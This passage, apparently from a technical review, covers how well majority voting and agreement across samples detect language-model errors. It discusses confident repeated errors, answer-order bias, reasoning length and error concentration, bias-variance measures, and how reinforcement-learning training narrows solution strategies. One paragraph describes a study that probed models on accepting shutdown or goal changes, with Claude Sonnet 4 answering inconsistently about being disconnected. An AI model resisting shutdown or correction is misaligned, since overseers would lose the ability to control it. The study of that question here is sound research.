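Ding also tested three newer Claude models, with ten samples on each of the same 48 questions. Opus 4.7 had the highest mean agreement, 0.94, but its majority vote was correct on 58% of questions, against 63% for Sonnet 4.6. Among high-agreement answers, 36% were wrong for Opus 4.7, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 43% for Haiku 4.5. Ding reads this as the same pattern as with GPT-4.1, in which the most consistent model is overconfident. The evidence is thin, because the accuracy gap between Opus and Sonnet is only two questions and Ding could not control the temperature or turn off the models' internal reasoning. The results do show that newer models can still combine high agreement with frequent error.

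### Errors that recur

Ding's participants had overlapping questions, so their results can be compared to check whether wrong votes are accidents of sampling. If they were, another person who sampled the same model on the same question would often get a different result. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, 28% of the questions produced a confident error (agreement of at least 0.8 with at most 30% of the samples correct) for every participant who ran them, and 50% did so for at least one. On two questions, every participant's samples settled on C when the listed answer was B, even across different models.

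The word "every" overstates this, since an average of only 2.5 people ran each question under each condition. Some answer keys may also be wrong, so the model's repeated "error" could be correct. On AIME, confident errors were often different numbers rather than the same number repeated.

Some of the agreement on GPQA Diamond may also come from the order of the answer options. All 50 samples for a question use the same order, so a model that favors certain letters will agree with itself more, whatever the options contain. Ding tested this by shuffling the options on 48 questions. GPT-4.1's winning answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on only 35%. Both models also chose D only about 15% of the time, although it was correct a quarter of the time.

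Shuffling also lowered vote accuracy, from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. A preference for certain letters does not alone explain the drop, because the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters before the shuffle. The confidence intervals for GPT-4.1 mini overlap, so some of its drop may be noise. The instability of the winning answers is better evidence that position matters.

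Different models share some of their errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, or 71%, where Ding calculates that chance would give 38%. For Opus 4.7 the overlap was 6 of 12, which could be chance. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found 159 cases in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong, 3.5 times as many as they would expect if the two models' errors were independent. That excess could arise even if the models share no misconception, because the same questions may be hard for both.

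*MortarBench* (2026) has the same difficulty. It gave models two sets of documents for each question about a mortgage application and compared the errors made with each set. For GPT-5.5, an error with one set made an error with the other 6.8 times as likely, and for a Gemini model 10.7 times. The paper concludes that most errors come from false beliefs and not from random variation, but guessing can also produce a ratio close to GPT-5.5's. If a model guessed with a 50% chance of error on a fifth of the questions and had a 1% chance of error on the rest, an error with one set would make an error with the other about seven times as likely, even though the model held no fixed wrong answers. To show that an error is stable, researchers need many samples on the same question, or at least a record of which wrong answer the model gave each time.

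### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the extreme case, in which a model always gives the same wrong answer. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as the model's greedy answer. Another language model judged whether the meanings matched, treating two answers as equivalent if each implied the other. Fifteen matching samples don't prove that the model always gives that answer. If it gave a different one 18% of the time, all 15 samples would still match about 5% of the time.

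The study counted self-consistent errors on trivia and science questions for two groups of 2024 models, Qwen2.5 with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 and 3.2 with 1 to 70 billion. As the models got larger, errors that varied between samples became much less common, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer mistakes overall, but checking for agreement could catch a smaller share of the remaining ones. This is compatible with the finding that larger models have better Brier scores, because a model can improve on average while its remaining errors become harder to spot.

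Methods for detecting errors did much worse on self-consistent ones. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of the answers varies between samples, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. On self-consistent errors it fell to 0.36 to 0.54, which is about chance or below. This follows almost directly from the definition, because Tan and colleagues had selected errors with no variation between samples, and a method that measures variation can't detect those. Some correct answers do vary between samples, so they could even look less reliable than the errors.

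The results for other methods are more informative because those methods don't depend on disagreement between samples. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 on the others. Tan and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activations. When they trained and tested a probe on the same kind of question, it reached 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on the others. So even when every sample agreed, the activations held some information about whether the answer was wrong. Adding a probe on a second model's activations improved detection.

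Self-consistent errors seem to overlap less between models than the GPQA results suggest. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The two results measure different things. Ding looked only at questions that both models got wrong, each with three wrong options. Tan and colleagues included questions that Llama answered correctly or inconsistently, and their open questions had many possible wrong answers. A second model may therefore catch many repeated errors on open questions but fewer on multiple-choice ones.

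### Whether voting harms most questions

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, 64 times on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Majority voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Yet by Bahuguna's count, it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. On the 151 questions for which Bahuguna had fixed predictions in advance, the figures were similar, at 60.3% and 65.6%.

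A question counts as harmed if a vote over 64 samples is less accurate on it than a single sample. Most questions had only 64 samples, so only one vote of that size was possible. If that vote was wrong but at least one sample was correct, the question counted as harmed, and the loss equaled its single-sample accuracy. A question with one correct sample out of 64 loses 1.6 percentage points but counts as much as the worst case for Qwen, which lost 47.

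The number of harmed questions is therefore almost the same as the number the vote got wrong. By the reported accuracies, Qwen's vote was wrong on about 125 questions, of which 112 counted as harmed, and Llama's was wrong on about 136, of which 130 counted as harmed. A program that picked one of the four letters at random would do worse on this measure than either model. Its most common letter would be wrong on about 75% of the questions, and nearly all of those would count as harmed because a few samples would be correct by luck. Yet voting has no effect on the average accuracy of random guesses.

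Still, the losses were not trivial. Bahuguna reports how often the vote was right at different levels of agreement. From those figures, the average loss on harmed questions must be between about 9 and 25 percentage points for Qwen and between about 8 and 20 for Llama. The gains were larger but fell on fewer questions. Where Qwen's vote was right, it beat a single sample by an average of somewhere between 21 and 46 points.

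"Most questions harmed" is therefore true by definition but overstates the practical damage. Some of the harmed questions probably have a clearly negative truth margin, but on others the top answers may be so close that a fresh batch of 64 samples would produce a different winner. The count of harmed questions does not separate these two kinds. Bahuguna's data do suggest that neither model was merely guessing. Qwen's accuracy varied between questions 25 times as much as it would have if all the questions had been equally hard, and on 45 of the 198 questions it was at most 5% or at least 95%. Qwen's gain in average accuracy is also uncertain, since its accuracy on the 151 questions held back for testing was 31.8% both with and without voting.

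Voting may help on some questions and hurt on others, so Bahuguna tested a rule that uses agreement to decide when to take a large vote. The rule first draws eight samples. If at least 75% of them agree, it returns their answer, and otherwise it takes a vote over 64. Its accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, each about 0.1 percentage points below always voting with 64 samples. None of the 22 settings he tried made a meaningful difference.

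This failure is partly due to the rule's design, because when six of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 will usually return the same answer, and the choice between the two rarely matters. Avoiding the harm would require detecting when the most common answer is wrong, and agreement was a poor guide to that. In the group of questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's vote was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right only 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than in Llama's lowest-agreement group. Llama's top group had just 35 questions, so that small difference means little, but there is no sign that agreement helped. Bahuguna leaves the reason open. He also measured how strongly Qwen preferred its chosen letter, but this did not show which of several conflicting samples to trust.

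The rule did save computation, using about 40 samples per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama instead of 64. Ding found a larger saving in a simulation with the GPT-4.1 data, where stopping once the samples agreed cut the average from 50 samples to about 20 with no increase in error. We would expect this if agreement mainly shows whether more samples would change the winning answer. Agreement was less useful for choosing between models. When Ding passed low-agreement questions to a larger model, accuracy peaked at 36%, while GPT-4.1 mini alone reached 40%.

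*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) shows that even an excellent confidence score may not improve any answers, because finding an error helps only if the replacement is correct. In tests with Qwen2.5-3B, agreement across reworded prompts separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). But a system that replaced low-agreement answers got exactly the same results as one that took a single sample, with more than four times as many model calls.

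Stronger models create another problem for such tests because they leave few errors to fix. Sethi gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a 2026 model, 60 problems from GSM8K, and the agreement rules never replaced a single answer. In a related test, a rule could have corrected at most four errors, but statistical significance required six. Finding no benefit under those conditions is almost no evidence about whether agreement could help on harder questions.

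### Why the samples agree

Zhang, Tang and colleagues examined how much of the agreement on wrong answers comes from a model's preference for one of them. For each question, they used some batches of samples to estimate how often the model gave each answer, then simulated independent draws with those probabilities and compared the results with a held-out batch. For five newer open models from the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 families, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement. For Ding's GPT-4.1 data, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. Allowing the model's preferences to differ between batches accounted for the rest. Each of those batches came from a participant with their own prompt, so differences in wording are a likely reason, although this can't be confirmed from the data.

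This fits the theory of voting, but it doesn't explain why the model gives one answer so often. The model may have learned a misconception that is common in its training data, which would also help explain why models from different companies choose the same wrong options. It may be biased toward a certain answer letter, or misread an ambiguous sentence the same way each time. Ding suggests that training on human preferences may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be correct, but he did not test this. Tan and colleagues also leave the cause open. When the agreed answer is correct, the model may have worked it out reliably or memorized it.

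Any of these causes can produce the same 45 matching answers out of 50. Comparing different models does not identify the cause either, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, or a reasoning model and an ordinary one, differ in many ways at once. To find the effect of one cause, researchers have to change it and keep the rest of the model fixed, as *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) does by turning the reasoning chain on and off in the same model.

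## Whether reasoning makes wrong answers agree or scatter

Two 2026 studies of Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025, seem to contradict each other. In one, a model's wrong answers coincided more often when it reasoned at length before answering. In the other, the models' errors varied more from sample to sample when they reasoned longer. The studies changed different things and measured different quantities, and a short formula shows that both results can be true of the same samples.

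### One set of weights, with reasoning on and off

A setting in Qwen3's prompt template determines whether the model writes a long block of reasoning before its answer. The weights stay the same, so researchers can study the effect of reasoning without comparing two models. Bahuguna had tried this with a hosted model, but the provider accepted the setting and ignored it. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Asaad Althoubi ran the open weights instead.

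Althoubi drew eight samples per question in each mode from the Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, at temperature 0.6. The 1,171 questions came from three sets of math problems (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice tests (GPQA Diamond, with four options, and MMLU-Pro, with ten).

With the reasoning setting off, the models still wrote about 1,400 tokens per question, far more than a bare answer needs. They wrote 6,300 with it on. The experiment therefore probably compares long reasoning with short reasoning rather than with none.

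To measure how often errors coincide, Althoubi uses the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn from the samples on one question are the same. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

In the earlier example of ten samples, A came up five times, the correct answer B three times, and C and D once each. The index uses only the seven wrong samples, which form 7 × 6 = 42 ordered pairs. The answers match in only the 5 × 4 = 20 pairs where both are A, so the index is 20/42, or about 0.48. It would be 1 if all seven wrong answers were the same, and 0 if all seven were different.

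The index limits how much wrong answers can concentrate on one answer in a vote. The share of the model's wrong-answer probability that falls on the most likely wrong answer (κ in the truth-margin formula) lies between the index and its square root. On a question with an index of 0.30, the correct answer's probability must therefore exceed a threshold somewhere between 23% and 35% for it to be the most likely answer. At an index of 0.49, the threshold is between 33% and 41%.

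Althoubi averaged the index over all questions with at least two wrong samples. In the table, each arrow goes from reasoning off to reasoning on.

| Benchmark | Model | Collision index | Index on shared questions | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.37 → 0.46 | 522 → 339 |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.30 → 0.49 | 0.30 → 0.45 | 542 → 334 |
| AIME | 8B | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.13 → 0.26 | 292 → 143 |
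| AIME | 32B | 0.10 → 0.19 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 324 → 152 |
| AMC | 8B | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.14 → 0.27 | 106 → 67 |
| AMC | 32B | 0.16 → 0.59 | Too few questions | 122 → 52 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.64 → 0.77 | 4 → 4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.61 → 0.74 | 0.65 → 0.75 | 4 → 4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.62 → 0.74 | 10 → 10 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.59 → 0.77 | 0.68 → 0.77 | 10 → 10 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, which would happen about once in 1,000 tries if reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent. The comparisons are not independent, because the two models belong to one family and answered the same questions. Althoubi prefers the more cautious summary that each of two models showed a rise on all five benchmarks.

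Differences in accuracy could distort this comparison. With reasoning on, the 8B model gave two or more wrong answers on only 25 questions in MATH-500, against 117 with reasoning off, and those 25 may be questions with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the calculation on the questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. The index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough questions, by a median of 0.12. The 95% confidence interval excludes zero in only three of the nine, all on multiple-choice tests (the paper's text gives four, but its table shows three). On mathematics, the evidence is five small rises, each measured on 12 to 28 questions.

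Grading errors might explain part of the rise on mathematics. If the answer key is wrong, or the grading program rejects a correct answer because of its unusual format, the more accurate mode will repeat the correct answer and the program will record a repeated error. On MATH-500, the 8B model's rise was 0.08 over 21 shared questions. Three faulty questions, each with an index of 1 in the more accurate mode and 0.4 in the other, would be enough to produce it.

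A model that makes fewer errors will produce fewer distinct answers even if its errors are as scattered as before. The fall in distinct answers is therefore weaker evidence of lost diversity than Althoubi suggests by presenting it as a direct count. On AIME, the 8B model's distinct answers fell by half, from 292 to 143, while its wrong answers, calculated from the reported accuracies, fell by almost three quarters, from about 537 to 144.

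Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem, because both modes used every available letter and only the shares changed. A preference for certain letters could still explain the change. Althoubi argues that it can't, since such a preference depends only on the weights and the prompt, which stayed fixed. But the model's choice of letter also depends on the reasoning that precedes it, so the preference could be stronger in one mode than in the other. Shuffling the options, as Ding did, would test this.

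Four other models gave similar results on MATH-500. Before the results were available, Althoubi had predicted that every reasoning model would have an index above 0.45 and every other model an index below it, and all eight model settings fit the prediction. The multiple-choice tests had exceptions, all involving Google's Gemma 3 models, which don't have a reasoning mode but sometimes had a higher index than the Olmo 3 reasoning models.

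### What the concentration costs a vote

If wrong answers coincide more often, voting should help less, and the raw gains seem to show this. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of taking one gave the 8B model 25 more correct answers with reasoning off, but only 8 more with reasoning on.

The raw gains are misleading because the two modes had different numbers of errors to correct. A single sample was wrong on 78 of the 500 questions with reasoning off and on 26 with it on. Voting removed 32% of these errors with reasoning off and 31% with it on. For the 32B model, the figures were 30% and 29%. Althoubi reports that an earlier version of the paper compared the raw gains and drew the wrong conclusion.

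Wrong answers agreed more often with reasoning on, yet voting corrected about the same share of errors. This is because agreement among wrong answers affects the vote only when a minority of the samples are correct and could still win if the wrong ones scattered. If most samples are correct, they win anyway, and if none are, voting can't help. With reasoning on, the model was mostly wrong on far fewer questions. The share of questions with three or fewer correct samples out of eight fell from 37% to 14% on average. For the 8B model, it fell from 80% to 17% on AIME but only from 47% to 34% on GPQA Diamond.

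On questions with one to three correct samples, the vote seemed to fail more often with reasoning on. For the 8B model, it picked the correct answer 7% of the time with reasoning on and 13% with it off. For the 32B model, the figures were 15% and 20%. These differences are in the direction the theory predicts but could be chance. They also have little effect on total accuracy, because each reasoning model had between 47 and 107 such questions out of 1,171. A six-point drop on those questions means at most about seven fewer correct answers, or roughly half a percentage point overall.

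Althoubi writes that the two effects roughly cancel, referring to the share of errors that voting corrects. But accuracy was much higher with reasoning on. The 8B model's vote on MATH-500 was 96.4% accurate with reasoning and 89.4% without it.

Agreement was also a slightly worse guide to correctness with reasoning on. For the 8B model, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other four benchmarks together, and the 32B model showed the same pattern. The fall did not appear on every benchmark and was not clearly larger than chance on any of them. Still, it fits the rise in the collision index, because high agreement is less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones when the wrong answers agree more.

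Althoubi offers this as the missing explanation for Bahuguna's finding that agreement could not show when to take a large vote. But Bahuguna's two models have no reasoning mode, so their repeated errors must have another source. Althoubi's attempts to recover the lost questions by weighting votes with confidence measures also failed.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, started from a question about safety. When a very capable AI system fails, will it steadily pursue a wrong goal, or will it behave erratically? They turned this into a measurement by splitting a model's error on each question into two parts:

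$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how far individual samples stray from that average. Error-incoherence is the variance summed over a set of questions, divided by the total error:

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}$$

A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a value near 1 means almost all the error comes from differences between samples.

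Each of the ten samples from the earlier example can be written as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the others. The average of the ten is (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), and the correct answer, B, is (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared bias is the squared distance between these two, 0.25 + 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.76. The variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own average, 0.64. The total error is their sum, 1.40, and the error-incoherence is the variance's share of it, 0.64/1.40, or about 0.46.

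This is the Brier version of the split. Hägele and colleagues used a logarithmic version for their main multiple-choice results and report the same pattern with both. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, all from 2025, and Qwen3 with reasoning on, drawing at least 30 samples per question. On GPQA and MMLU, a general knowledge exam, the 30 samples came from ten prompts with different worked examples, three samples from each. Ordinary self-consistency uses the same prompt for every sample, so the variance on these tests also includes the model's sensitivity to the prompt. The main GPQA results for the three commercial models use the probabilities each model stated for every option, so a model's samples could differ even when they favored the same letter.

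Some readers objected to the measure. The LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Nearly all of its error is variance, but it makes hardly any errors. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Both points are correct, because the measure is the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount of error. In the discussion under the post, one of the study's authors agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team then revised its summary to refer to incoherence in errors throughout. This narrower meaning is the useful one for studying repeated sampling.

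### Longer reasoning and more variable errors

Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long each model reasoned about them. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. It was also higher in the groups with more actions on SWE-bench, where a model fixes real software bugs over many steps and unit tests check the result.

Models reason longer about harder questions and get more of them wrong, so this comparison mixes the effects of length and difficulty. To separate them, the team split the samples on each question at the median length. The longer half had markedly higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although average accuracy was similar. Difficulty can't explain the gap, because both halves contain answers to the same questions.

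Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning chain, but the researchers did not set those lengths. A chain may run long because an early attempt failed or because the model tried several approaches that conflicted. In that case the length is a result of the trouble, not its cause. When the researchers instead asked for more reasoning through the commercial models' settings, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model but Sonnet 4.

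The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. The team grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they tested (32 billion parameters) reasoned about them. On the easiest questions, error-incoherence fell as models got larger, so the remaining errors were more consistent. This resembles Tan and colleagues' finding about self-consistent errors in larger models. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose. Bias and variance both fell with model size there too, but variance fell more slowly than bias. The trend is noisy, and Llama 3 models did not show it.

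In his reply to critics, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, called the relationship with capability complex and the one with task length "extremely robust". In another experiment in the paper, small networks learned to imitate an optimization algorithm, and bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. That variance is between different starting points under greedy decoding, so it is weak evidence about repeated samples on one question.

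The safety questions asked models about topics like being shut down or accepting changes to their goals. In the multiple-choice form, the target was the answer labeled safe, and error-incoherence again tended to rise with the length of reasoning. This is weaker evidence than the GPQA result because the team left out question sets that showed no noticeable trend. In one example from the paper, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every sample when asked about being disconnected, but the team chose that example for its unusually high variance.

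The team also removed the options and let the models answer freely. Free answers have no single correct text to compare with, so the team used an OpenAI embedding model to convert each answer to a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far apart the answers to each question were. This spread also grew with longer reasoning, with a few exceptions. Some of the spread may come from answers that take the same position in different words.

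Finally, the team tested ensembling, or averaging several samples together, by drawing 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaging its stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. In the ten-sample example, averaging in groups of eight would cut the variance from 0.64 to 0.08 and the error-incoherence from 46% to about 10%, but the average would still favor A, the wrong answer.

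Unlike an average, a majority vote discards the minority's share. When the most likely answer is wrong, voting makes the error more consistent. With enough samples from that distribution, the vote returns A every time, which reduces the variance to zero but raises the squared bias from 0.76 to 2 and the total error from 1.40 to 2.

### Forcing a model to keep reasoning

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) changed the length of reasoning directly. When a model was about to end its reasoning, they blocked the end marker and added the word "Wait" so that it continued, and they repeated this several times. They used small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

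As reasoning got longer, accuracy rose and then fell. On GSM8K, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% at 385 tokens to 87.3% at about 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. The paper's measure of entropy rose with length, from 0.23 to 2.79 at about 6,100 tokens. On MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points, then to 3.0 as accuracy fell below its starting level.

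Ghosal and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning mainly adds randomness and that even the early gains are an illusion. They model both answers and rewards as bell curves. If the answers cluster tightly around the wrong place, spreading them out brings more of them near the right one, but spreading them too far leaves few of them there. In this model, more spread helps only while the combined variance of the two curves is smaller than the squared distance between their centers. But the language model was already right 82% of the time on GSM8K. More randomness would lower its accuracy on the questions it usually got right, so it could raise the average only by gaining more on the rest. The first "Wait" is at least as likely to have led the language model to find and correct some mistakes.

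The entropy figures measure agreement among answers sampled from the same chain, not among independent samples. After each "Wait", the team kept the chain written so far and sampled several answers from that point. A low value shows that the model has settled on an answer by the end of one chain, but another chain could settle just as firmly on a different answer. Althoubi takes the low starting values as a sign that the answers were already concentrated, but the voting results in the same paper suggest otherwise. When Ghosal and colleagues used 16,000 tokens on separate chains of normal length and took a majority vote, the smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K rose by about 10 points. That could not have happened if the chains had nearly always agreed.

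The highest entropy values probably reflect more than the final answers. At an entropy of 3.0, the model was still right on 78% of MATH-500. If both numbers described final answers, the other 22% would have to be spread over more than a thousand different wrong answers per question, even with entropy measured in bits. Differences in how the model worded its responses are a more likely source. The experiment does show that accuracy falls when these small models have to continue far past the point where they would have stopped, but it doesn't show whether their wrong answers scatter or coincide.

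### How both results can hold

The collision index leaves out correct answers, while error-incoherence counts every difference between samples, including switches between the right answer and a wrong one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability $p$, and two of its wrong answers coincide with probability $C$. In the Brier version, the variance is the probability that two samples differ, $1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2C$, and the total error is $2(1-p)$. Dividing the first by the second gives the error-incoherence on that question:

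$$\frac{1 + p - (1-p)\,C}{2}$$

Reasoning can increase both the collision index, which lowers error-incoherence, and accuracy, which raises it. On a hypothetical question where the 8B model matches its AIME averages, $p$ is 0.19 and $C$ is 0.14 with reasoning off, so the error-incoherence is 0.54. With reasoning on, $p$ is 0.72 and $C$ is 0.26, so the error-incoherence is 0.82. The wrong answers coincide almost twice as often, yet a larger share of the error comes from variance, because the model now usually answers correctly and its errors are departures from its usual answer. Real questions vary widely around these averages, so this is an illustration, not an estimate for the benchmark.

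Error-incoherence can also rise across a set of questions without any change in how wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model always gets 95 of 100 easy questions right and always gives one fixed wrong answer to each of the other 5. Its error-incoherence is 0. On each of 100 harder questions, it is right half the time and otherwise gives one fixed wrong answer. Its error-incoherence is now 0.5, but the collision index is 1 in both sets. Hägele and colleagues found higher error-incoherence on questions with longer reasoning, which may be partly because more of those questions were ones the models could answer only some of the time.

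The split at median length is harder to explain this way, since average accuracy was similar in the two halves. If accuracy was also similar question by question, the formula implies that wrong answers coincided less among the longer chains. That would still be compatible with Althoubi's result. Switching reasoning on makes every chain longer, however hard the question is for the model, whereas the longer half of a set of samples may contain the chains that went wrong. Long reasoning could therefore make wrong answers coincide more overall, even if those from the longest chains on each question coincide the least.

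| | Reasoning switched on or off | Natural length of reasoning | Forced continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Althoubi | Hägele and colleagues | Ghosal and colleagues |
| Who sets the length | The researcher chooses the mode | The model, chain by chain | The researchers, by blocking the end |
| Measure | How often two wrong answers coincide | Variance as a share of all error | Entropy of what follows one chain |
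| Result with more reasoning | Wrong answers coincide more | Errors vary more | Entropy rises |

No one seems to have computed both measures on the same samples. Althoubi's released records include the answer and length of every sample, so both could be computed from them. However, with eight samples per question, each half of a median split would have only four.

Switching Qwen3's reasoning on and off cannot show what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does to a model's answers, because both modes use the same trained weights. If the training had narrowed the answers equally in both modes, the collision index would have shown no difference between them. Althoubi's experiment isolates the effect of writing a long chain of reasoning in a model already trained to write one. Measuring the effect of the training requires a comparison with the model before that training.

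## Comparing models before and after training on verifiable rewards

Researchers study how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes a model's answers by sampling the model before training, when it is called the base model, and again afterward. In most comparisons, the trained model is right more often on a single sample, but its samples vary less. With hundreds of samples per question, the base model sometimes solves more questions. Researchers disagree about whether this means the model lost some ability during training.

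### Why a reward for correctness can narrow solutions

The checker gives every correct answer the same reward, however the model reached it. Even so, a short calculation shows that the training favors whichever correct method was already the most common.

Suppose a model can approach a question with several strategies, each of which always ends in the same answer. The model gives strategy $i$ a score $\theta_i$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $\pi_i$. The reward $r_i$ is 1 if the strategy's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so the model's accuracy $J$ is the total probability of its correct strategies. Training moves each score in the direction that raises $J$, by an amount proportional to the slope

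$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - J)$$

For a correct strategy, the slope is $\pi_i(1-J)$. The logarithm of the ratio between two strategies' probabilities equals the difference between their scores, so for two correct strategies $i$ and $j$

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = (1-J)(\pi_i - \pi_j)$$

If strategy $i$ is more common than $j$, the right-hand side is positive and $i$'s lead grows. Both strategies earn the same reward each time the model uses them, but the model uses $i$ more often, so training reinforces it more often.

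For example, suppose a model uses correct strategy A with probability 0.30, correct strategy B with probability 0.10, and a single wrong strategy the rest of the time. Following the slope gives these probabilities as accuracy rises:

| Accuracy | Strategy A | Strategy B | Wrong strategy | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 3 to 1 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8 to 1 |
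| 99% | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 24 to 1 |

At 90% accuracy, B is as likely as it was at the start, but its share of the correct samples has fallen from 25% to 11%. At 99%, its share is 4%. The narrowing slows as accuracy approaches 100%, because the factor $1-J$ shrinks. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that the reward does not depend on how the correct samples are divided. A model that always uses A and one that splits its samples evenly between A and B both earn the maximum, so the outcome depends on the path training takes.

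### What the simple model leaves out

The calculation uses exact probabilities, but real training uses only a small batch of samples for each question. If two correct strategies are equally likely, the formula predicts no change, yet one of them will usually come up more often in a batch by luck, and its lead can then grow. Lochab and colleagues saw this in a toy model with three correct outputs. When all the outputs started equally likely, training settled on one of the correct ones at random. Small batches also often miss rare strategies, and training can't reinforce a strategy that doesn't appear. A strategy with a probability of 0.01 appears in only about 15% of batches of 16 samples.

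Most of the studies below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the training method behind DeepSeek-R1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which with large groups replaces the factor $1-J$ with $\sqrt{(1-J)/J}$. This raises the factor from 0.10 to 0.33 at 90% accuracy, and from 0.01 to 0.10 at 99%. On a single question, the division changes only the speed of training, because it scales the updates for all strategies equally. Across many questions, it gives more weight to those the model already almost always answers correctly, where accuracy can improve only a little but narrowing can continue.

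Many training runs also include a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this penalty determines which policy is best when the reward alone does not. As the penalty becomes very weak, the best policy approaches the base model restricted to its correct outputs. In the example above, that policy would use A 75% of the time and B 25%, the same 3 to 1 ratio as at the start. A real training run may stop far from this optimum.

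The formula's largest omission is probably that a language model uses the same weights for every question, so training on one question changes the answers to others. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) measured this effect in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, using batches of 64 to 128 questions. A question's own samples accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in how two Qwen3 models responded to it, and less than 1% in a Llama model. Whether a strategy spreads therefore depends mainly on whether it also earns rewards on other questions. The formula describes a real pressure toward common strategies, but it can't predict how much a given model will narrow.

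### Coverage before and after training

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) affects coverage, the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct (pass@k). They reasoned that if RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained model should solve more problems than the base model no matter how many attempts both get.

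The mathematics experiments compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that other teams had trained by RLVR alone, without first showing them worked solutions. Other experiments tested models for programming and for mathematics with images, most of which had some instruction tuning before RLVR. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at temperature 0.6. They usually generated 128 samples per question, but 1,024 for the hardest mathematics sets.

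They estimated coverage for smaller values of $k$ with the formula from the ten-sample example, which gives the share of possible groups of $k$ samples that contain at least one correct sample. The formula is unbiased, so its average over many repetitions equals the true coverage. A simpler estimate, $1-(1-c/n)^k$ for $c$ correct samples out of $n$, is too low on average. The estimates at the far end of each curve are the noisiest because, when $k$ equals $n$, only one group is possible and each question counts as either solved or unsolved.

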